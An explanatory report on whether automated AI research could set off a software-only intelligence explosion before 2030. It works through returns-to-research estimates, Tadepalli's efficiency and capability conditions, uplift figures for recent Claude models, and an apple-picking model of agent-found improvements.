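# Whether a software-only intelligence explosion is plausible before 2030, and who leads in AI if progress depends on industry

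## What is a software-only intelligence explosion, and what is the alternative?

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress that would take years at recent rates takes months or less, while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. The main alternative is industrial scale-up, in which AI improves only as fast as people can supply it with more chips, data centres, power and factories. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed a software-only explosion since at least the 1960s. It became a practical question only recently, because until a few years ago people did nearly all the work of improving AI. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose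 co-authors include the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

### Compute, software and effective compute

Compute means computing hardware and the calculations it performs. AI companies use it in three ways. Training compute makes a model, the finished system that answers questions or writes code. Experiment compute tests research ideas in trial runs that never become a product. Inference compute runs a finished model for customers or for the company's own researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put 90% of its research and development compute into experiments and only 10% into final training runs.

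Software progress is any improvement in AI that needs no additional or better chips. It covers better algorithms, better data, new training methods, and tools that let an existing model do more. Researchers usually measure it by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a developer in 2026 needs about 1/700 of the training compute needed in 2019 to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released that year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. Estimates that count more than the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a factor of about six a year, and others range from 3.5 to 10.

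Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 chips. A year later it has 3,000 chips, and its researchers have found methods that need a third of the compute for the same result. Its effective compute has grown ninefold, so the new training run is equivalent to one on 9,000 chips with the old methods. If the company had stayed at 1,000 chips, the same growth would have taken two years, with efficiency tripling each year. Software progress would therefore have to be twice as fast to keep up the old pace on fixed chips.

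A software-only intelligence explosion would have to fit three years of progress into months. Effective compute was growing about tenfold a year in the period before Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), so three years of progress at that rate means a thousandfold increase. On a fixed stock of chips, that increase would have to come from efficiency alone. At the rate Epoch AI gives, six times a year, efficiency gains would take nearly four years to produce it.

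The multiplication is only an approximation, because some software improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when training compute is high. Some past software progress may therefore have happened only because the supply of chips was growing at the same time.

Effective compute is also a measure of inputs, and a model's capabilities are harder to measure. Two scales are in common use. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Cunningham and colleagues consider both scales flawed, but the scales make "years of progress" easier to picture. In 2023 the best systems could manage AI research tasks that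 take an expert seconds, and by 2026, Chan and colleagues report, they could manage tasks that take hours to days. A software-only intelligence explosion would fit roughly that much progress into months.

### Good's argument and the premise it needs

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to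 keep it under control.

Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that stopping at ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could get that far could reach ultraintelligence for double the money.

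The argument also requires that each improvement not be too much harder than the last, a premise Good did not state. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of software quality doubles the amount of research AI can do. If the next doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the previous one, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and the one after that arrives sooner still. If it takes three times as much work, it arrives in one and a half times the time, and progress slows even though the AI researchers keep getting better. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. Researchers express this as the returns to research, or *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With research fully automated and nothing else in short supply, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

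AI research may not fall on the favourable side of that line. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up a steady rate of progress has taken substantially more research labour as the easier discoveries ran out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore recast Good's argument as a question about growth rates, asking how much further improvement a mind gets from using its thinking to improve itself. That question has to be settled by measurement, though Good treated the answer as certain when he wrote "unquestionably".

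Good also included hardware in the process. He imagined a machine improving itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment", which would have to be manufactured.

### Three feedback loops and their delays

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops through which better AI can lead to better AI.

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, and the improved AI then works on the same problems. Some gains are immediate. If new code halves the computation a model needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Fine-tuning an existing model is also quick. Training a new leading model from scratch is the slow step and takes about three months.

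This loop could be powerful because an AI company can run many copies of a model at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks of up to eight hours, models used about 500,000 tokens. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say this could be about ten times too high or too low. Even the low end, 2 million, is far above the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes models that match expert researchers and need no more computing power to run than today's, and current models still fail at some debugging work that experienced people can do.

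In the chip technology loop, AI would do the research for companies such as the chip designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. Chips would get better without any increase in the number of factories, and better chips would allow better AI. Manufacturers can often start making a new Nvidia design immediately, but they still need many months to produce a useful number of chips. Improvements to ASML's machines take longer, because ASML has to build the new machines and manufacturers have to install them before production can start.

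In the third loop, chip production, AI and robots would increase the number of chips by doing everything from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories. This loop has the longest delay because a new chip factory takes years to build. It would probably also start last, because building factories requires advanced robots and much knowledge of chipmaking passes from master to apprentice, whereas AI companies already have the data on their own research work.

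The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle its "generation time". The software loop could have the shortest, but Forethought thought it the least likely to accelerate on its own, putting the chance at about 50%, against 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are rough judgements from early 2025 that set aside human obstacles such as regulation, but there is a reason for the order. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials hold out, but doubling the number of researchers may well not double the ideas they find, so the software loop depends most on the premise missing from Good's argument.

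### Automation, acceleration and compression

Discussions of the subject often run together three claims that can come apart.

Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI can, by itself and at equal cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. Even then, companies might still employ people to do this research, because new methods spread slowly or because of regulation. Before AI research is automatable, AI gives researchers an uplift, the factor by which it multiplies the work they get done. Full automation would probably cause a jump in the pace of progress, but progress would slow again if the software loop were too weak.

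A different claim, called self-sustaining acceleration, is that progress would keep speeding up with no growth in chips or human researchers. Whether this happens depends on the strength of every link in the loop. Economists express that strength as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. Even with full automation, progress might not keep speeding up, because ideas could become harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. Acceleration can also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already run at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double their speed, so progress from that source has to end.

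The strongest claim is that years of progress would take months or less. Self-sustaining acceleration is necessary for this, as Chan and colleagues note, but it is not enough. If the pace of progress doubled once every ten years with no new chips or researchers, the acceleration would be self-sustaining but too slow to count as an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case where AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which some of the equations in this literature produce. Chan and colleagues mean the compression of years of progress into months, and this report uses the term in their sense from here on. The distinction matters for judging the objections. Ord shows that growth to infinity in finite time is impossible unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. He is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, since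 most of them think the equations stop matching reality before then. Growth that stays finite could still be fast enough to fit three years of progress into six months.

### Industrial scale-up

Industrial scale-up is growth in AI capability that depends on building more chips, data centres, power supply and factories. It includes growth from better chips, because factories have to make them before anyone can use them. Much of recent AI progress has been of this kind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

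A single company can grow for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so the leading developers still had room to expand this way. Once they hold most of the supply, their growth depends much more directly on how many chips the world can make.

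The case for expecting this route is that research needs both researchers, who think of ideas and write the code to test them, and compute to run the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, observes that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is useful only if researchers supply something worth running. Economists call two inputs complements if a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve, and substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. If AI labour and experiment compute are strong complements, a shortage of chips will hold up even millions of automated researchers. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as the result of investment in compute. This assumption rules out a runaway process in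 software alone, so the model can show what would follow if progress depended on compute in this way, but not that it does.

The two routes can also happen in sequence. In one scenario that Forethought consider plausible, software improves rapidly until effective compute has risen about a thousandfold, then stalls, and further progress requires new chips and factories. Industrial growth could later accelerate too, if robots did most of the building.

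A software-only explosion would favour whoever already owns the most AI chips and has the best algorithms, which today mostly means American companies. Industrial scale-up would give more influence to countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and to those that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

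## When does AI research on AI speed itself up?

Suppose AI does all the research that improves AI, and a shortage of chips never slows it down. Progress then speeds up if the AI workforce grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Economists use an equation to compare these two effects.

### The equation

The economist Charles Jones published the original version in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Chan and colleagues apply this form of it to AI software:

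dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is effective research labour, the amount of useful research that people and AI systems do. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually expect λ to be lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others.

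The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Its meaning is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, every doubling of software quality divides the growth rate by 2^β, so if β is 1, the growth rate halves with each doubling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already made and can't make again. One was removing duplicated text from web training data, and the other was correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

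Chan and colleagues assume that once AI does all the research, research labour grows in proportion to software quality, so that E = kA for some constant k. This is easy to justify if quality means inference efficiency, because software that needs half the compute to run lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If quality means training efficiency, a gain produces a more capable model instead of more copies. E = kA then holds only if the AI researchers' usefulness rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

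Putting kA in place of E gives:

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio *r* = λ/β. When *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. When *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and when *r* is below 1, it falls and progress fades.

This *r* is also the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) write the same condition as φ + λ > 1, where φ = 1 − β. They find that it applies only if AI labour can substitute for experiment compute.

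### Two runs of the equation

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which they get by averaging estimates from three subfields of AI. That makes *r* about 1.39 and λ − β equal to 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. Those nine doublings take about 17 months in total. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

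With an *r* of 0.7, the same calculation shows progress slowing down. If β stays at 1.01 and λ falls to 0.71, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 0.81, so the next one takes 23% longer. Nine doublings take nine years, and the last one takes two of those years. Software never stops improving in this case, but it improves more slowly than at the start, even when AI researchers are hundreds of times as productive.

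Months needed for each doubling of software quality:

| Doubling | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 4.5 | 16 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 24 |
| All nine | 17 | 41 | 108 |

The example is cautious in that it starts at today's pace and leaves out any jump when AI takes over the research. But it is much less reliable than the condition on *r*, because *r* determines only whether progress accelerates, while the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never got in each other's way. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) is the source of the estimates. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic.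 They say the data are too thin to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a λ of 0.6, though they know of no good evidence for that value. With it and the same *r* of 1.39, a tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of 17 months. It would also require software to improve about a millionfold (20 doublings), compared with a few hundredfold for Chan and colleagues.

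*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold from a different model. It uses the ratio of how much each improvement adds to later research productivity to how quickly research gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, gains compound from one generation of AI to the next. More money, staff or compute can speed up progress without changing this ratio, so rapid progress doesn't prove that the ratio is above 1. The ratio can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. If companies learn enough from one another's advances, gains can compound across the industry even if no single company could sustain the process alone.

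### Harder ideas in other fields

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, provides the best-known evidence that research gets harder in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. Its finding means that β in the equation is above zero.

Even so, *r* could still be 1 or higher. In the 17-month example β is 1.01, so a fixed team would see its rate of progress halve with every doubling of software quality. Progress accelerates anyway because better AI software also enlarges the research team, whereas a better wheat variety does not produce more plant breeders. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated AI research could achieve the same growth in months or years at today's pace of efficiency gains.

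β for software could still rise toward the larger values seen in other fields. Davidson and Houlden interpret evidence from Bloom and colleagues, among others, as showing that returns diminish more steeply in most other fields than in software, and they expect software to become more like those fields as it matures.

The comparison is not exact, however. Bloom and colleagues measured research input in money, which pays for equipment as well as people, while the software loop holds equipment roughly fixed. If they had counted only labour's contribution, their returns would have been lower. They could also study only fields where they could match results to the research behind them, which is a problem for estimates of AI too. They wanted to include the falling price of light, for example, but could not assemble a record of all the relevant work, from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs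 and LEDs.

### How researchers estimate *r*

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of research output by the growth rate of research input. This works because, if software quality grows at a constant rate, the equation implies that E^λ rises as fast as A^β. The growth rate of labour times λ then equals the growth rate of quality times β, so the growth rate of quality divided by that of labour is λ/β, which is *r*. If the number of researchers doubles while efficiency rises 2.6-fold, which is 1.4 doublings, *r* is 1.4.

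Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho describe this method and more careful statistical ones in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), written for Epoch AI. They consider simple division suitable only for rough calculations and warn that it can mislead when λ is small. Their case studies gave an *r* of about 0.8 for computer chess, based on the Stockfish program's record from 2013 to 2024, and about 1.4 for computer vision. Epoch AI's estimates for three kinds of problem-solving software ranged from 1.1 to 3.5. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, used 1.25 as a typical value for software and allowed for roughly tenfold uncertainty in the parameter behind it.

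Eth and Davidson drew heavily on these estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025). They argued that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does all the work, which makes an explosion plausible.

Later that year Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models have the highest estimate and the only 90% interval entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so *r* could be above or below 1 in those subfields.

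The language-model result rests on little data, though it seems to support the idea of an explosion. For each subfield, Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for software efficiency, with no record of how it varied, so they had to assume steady progress. They made up for the missing data with prior assumptions chosen to be fairly neutral. Erdil and colleagues point out that identifying the equation's parameters from data alone requires at least four observations of software quality.

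Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and adjust it for the situation they want to predict. They double it to 2.8 because better training makes AI researchers more capable, in addition to letting them run on less compute. They raise it to about 4 for improvements after the first stage of training, which the original estimate leaves out. They lower it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer be growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find new easy gains on ever larger machines. Finally, they subtract 0.5 for the gains researchers will have used up by 2030, which leaves 1.2.

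They treat 1.2 as the median of a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a chance of about 60% that progress would accelerate after full automation, at least at first. Each adjustment is much larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. Without the doubling for more capable researchers, for instance, *r* would be below 1 even before the final subtraction. They chose doubling as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5.

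### Which way the estimates could be wrong

Nobody has a direct count of the labour behind a software improvement. Ho and Whitfill use the number of published papers in each subfield, which Chan and colleagues describe as a count of the people who published them. This misses contributions from other subfields. For example, the transformer relies on "residual connections", a technique that owes much to work in computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out some of the people responsible for progress in language models. A wider count would also include people whose work made no difference.

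The error makes *r* look too low if the number of uncounted researchers grew more slowly than the number counted, and too high if it grew faster. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field a narrow measure often grows far faster than a broad one because it starts from a small base, which makes *r* look too low. Ho and Whitfill suspect that counting only leading AI companies also makes *r* look too low, since staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities.

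A more serious problem is that growth in compute makes *r* look too high. Compute and software improved together, so crediting researchers with all the software progress includes gains that more chips made possible. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, software efficiency rose about threefold a year and staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an *r* of 1.3. But spending on compute also grew, by about 3.7-fold a year. If compute counts for two thirds of research input, roughly its share of research spending, total input grew slightly faster than efficiency, and *r* is just under 1. That is the return while compute keeps growing; with fixed compute and the same weights, Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates of *r* would fall by a factor of three, to below 1, though other assumptions about compute give smaller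 reductions.

Image recognition provides similar evidence. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden interpret the difference as a measure of how much researchers gained by moving to ever larger systems, and it accounts for their cut from 3 to 1.7.

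Estimates of *r* also leave out much of what has improved AI recently, which makes them too low. Most cover only pre-training, the first stage of training. They omit post-training, which teaches the model to reason or follow instructions, and the tools that developers build around the model. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, owed its abilities to post-training. Davidson and Houlden raise *r* by a little under half to allow for these gains, but this adjustment is a judgement, and they note that returns to post-training may diminish quickly unless the underlying model improves too.

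Nearly all the estimates for AI use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, which may rise at a different rate. If a new method halves the size of a model without making it worse, each copy needs half as much computation to run, so the company can run twice as many. The computation needed for training falls to about a quarter, because the smaller model needs half the computation for each piece of data and can also learn from half as much data. When efficiency gains come from smaller models, training efficiency therefore doubles twice for each doubling of the workforce, and the *r* that applies to the number of researchers is half the published one. For computer vision it would be 0.7, the value in the second run above.

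Other gains reduce the compute needed to train and run a model by similar amounts, and some techniques, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely, help mainly with running it. Davidson and Houlden allow for these techniques and estimate that *r* is between 1 and 2, counting only efficiency gains and before any reduction for fixed compute. Chan and colleagues add that inference efficiency may be growing faster than training efficiency. The price of reaching a given level of performance with a language model has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, although cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall.

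The number of copies may also be a poor measure of research ability. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to do what one genius can. If so, gains in capability would expand the workforce faster than the equation assumes. But Ho and Whitfill think that measuring software quality by intelligence instead of efficiency might show much slower growth, which would lower *r*.

The equation may not hold at the speed of an intelligence explosion. Economists have tested it where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and an explosion would involve growth hundreds of times faster. The equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. It predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in no time, but some problems can't be solved until others are, and experiments take time. Nor could *r* stay above 1 indefinitely,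 because software will eventually reach physical limits.

The compute bias is the best documented of these errors, and correcting for it can move *r* from above 1 to below it. Correcting for the omission of post-training could move it back. On present evidence an *r* above 1 is plausible, perhaps slightly more likely than not if compute is no obstacle, but nobody has measured it well enough to rule out the slow case. More years of the same data may not help much. Erdil and colleagues found that perhaps no available measure of research input explains progress significantly better in practice than the assumption that input makes no difference. Ho and Whitfill therefore call for experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments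 and running AI systems that do research, which outsiders now have to guess.

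## Can acceleration begin before AI does every research task?

The condition on *r* applies once AI does all the research. In 2026, AI does a large and growing part of it, and people do the rest. Whether progress can start to speed itself up before AI takes over the remaining human tasks depends on how much those tasks slow the rest of the research.

### Why the last human tasks matter so much

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 90 days of that work tenfold. That part now takes 9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days, which is about 5 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 10 times.

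When some tasks get faster, those that don't take up a growing share of the total and eventually limit the overall speed. Economists call this the Baumol effect. For this reason, Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks as separate influences on how much AI speeds up a field.

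The limit on the speed-up rises as AI learns to do more of the work. If the human share falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the largest possible speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 and then to 40. The limit can keep rising without AI ever doing all the work, so the important question is how quickly the human share shrinks. Chan and colleagues cite a model that combines software and hardware research, in which fast enough automation could set off an explosion even though some tasks are hard to automate.

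### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli calculates how fast progress must be for acceleration to begin before AI can do every research task in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

The standard equation combines the two, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The new model keeps that equation for progress, with λ for the benefit of more research at the same time and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find. It adds two relationships, in which A is the general level of AI technology and c is a constant:

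efficiency = c × A^η

share of tasks only people can do = A^(−μ)

When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η (eta) percent and the human-only share falls by μ (mu) percent. The last parameter, σ (sigma), measures how well extra output on one task can make up for a shortage on another. Extra output can't make up for any shortage when σ is 0, as in the 100-day project, and the tasks stop being complements when σ reaches 1.

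With chips and human researchers held fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1 − σ)β (capability)

The efficiency condition is that the supply of AI research labour grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. This is the earlier condition on *r*, applied to the efficiency of running AI. The capability condition is that the human-only share of tasks shrinks fast enough to keep those tasks from holding back progress. A higher σ makes this easier because abundant AI work can then make up for more of the work people don't get done.

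Neither kind of improvement can replace the other. Without enough capability, the tasks that people still have to do limit research output. If those are 10% of the tasks and σ is 0, unlimited AI labour can raise output to only 10 times what the people could produce alone. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is about 370 times, but acceleration still ends if the share of tasks that only people can do falls too slowly.

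If AI isn't efficient enough, a company has too few AI researchers, however many tasks they can do. Suppose its chips can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers alongside 1,000 people. Even if AI learns to do every task, the company has the equivalent of only 2,000 researchers. Progress slows because the fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks and ideas keep getting harder to find.

In this model, the share of research tasks that only humans can do approaches zero but never reaches it. Progress can still accelerate, so the model does not require full automation for a software-only explosion.

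### What recent trends imply

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a rate of return that must be above 1. Efficiency returns are λη/β, and capability returns are λμ/((1 − σ)β).

The calculation for efficiency divides its growth rate by that of research staff at leading AI companies. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. Half the weight in the efficiency figure comes from how fast the cost of running open models fell at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The other half comes from three estimates of training efficiency.

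Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The calculation then has three steps:

1. METR recorded how long skilled people took on 96 of its test tasks. From the longer ones, Tadepalli estimates how working hours are spread across short and long tasks. On this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
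2. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about 2.8 times a year.
3. Software accounts for an estimated 46% of that growth, and more training compute for the rest. Software alone would therefore add about 1.3 doublings a year, enough for AI to take over roughly 70% of the remaining human work each year.

That is 3.45 times as fast as the capability condition requires. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each drawing the six inputs at random from the ranges that published evidence supports.

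| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of simulations. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

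The capability figure of 3.45 is less certain than it looks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5, so the estimate is weak evidence about projects that last for months. Epoch AI also notes that tests of this kind leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli uses a value from models of the wider economy.

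Some of these weaknesses make the condition fail only in combination. If σ is 0, capability returns fall to about 1.35. If each doubling of the time horizon automates 30% of the remaining human work (the low end of Tadepalli's range) instead of 60%, returns fall to about 1.4. With both changes, they fall to about 0.54, and the condition fails.

The model includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of training or experiment compute can't stop an explosion in the model. It also leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, because AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a gain in efficiency.

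### How much research does a better model add?

Tadepalli's conditions describe where progress would eventually lead if these relationships held. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough now. They break it into three links and multiply them:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be about threefold a year, so the return is 1. For the third link they use the Epoch Capabilities Index and get 6.5, which means that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle link is the unknown, and the condition holds if it is above

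1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Gaining one point takes about 15% more efficiency, which at a return of 1 requires about 15% more cumulative research. For progress to keep speeding up on its own, a model that scores one point higher therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet this standard, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

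To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The difference is 16 points. Studies at the start of that period had not shown any clear uplift for engineers, and Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold uplift in a survey for the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

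ln 4 ÷ 16 = 1.39 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% a point. To meet the threshold over the same 16 points, the uplift would have had to be roughly tenfold.

Even 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Speeding up engineering also raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because research depends on compute as well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. But an average over 16 points would obscure any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the response is growing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

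The threshold could also change. The threefold growth in efficiency dates from 2024 and covers only the first stage of training. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, Epoch AI's broader figure, and research inputs grow at the same rate as before, the return to research would be 1.6 and the threshold would fall to about 9%, level with the estimate. But research inputs may also be growing more than threefold a year, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

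The least-known input is how research effort responds to capability, and Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on it. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also judge that gains have not reached the level an explosion needs, but that newer systems are probably getting close. This is compatible with Tadepalli's result, because feedback that is too weak today could become strong enough as AI takes over more tasks.

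### The apple-picking model

Using a figure such as 9% a point means treating all research progress as alike. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) separates the improvements that AI can find from those that only people can find. It compares an AI agent, a model that works through a task on its own, to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree.

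If the robot can reach a share h of the apples, the share left on the tree is

h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. If h is 0.6, agents can't pick the top 40%, however much a company spends on them. A company does best by using agents until the easy improvements run low, and then paying people to look for the rest.

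One agent might do as much as a person could in a week, but a second agent adds less because the first has already done the easy work. Each new generation of AI then brings a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the pace that people can manage. A series of these jumps could look like smooth growth from outside, because companies release new models often.

Efforts to speed up the training of small language models fit this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes over two days. About 20 helped, and together they made training about 11% faster, but Karpathy did not consider them groundbreaking research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible on fixed hardware, people invented a training method called Muon that cut the time by 21%. Developers of much larger models have since adopted it. The AI contributions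 that Cunningham and Shetty describe saved about 1% each.

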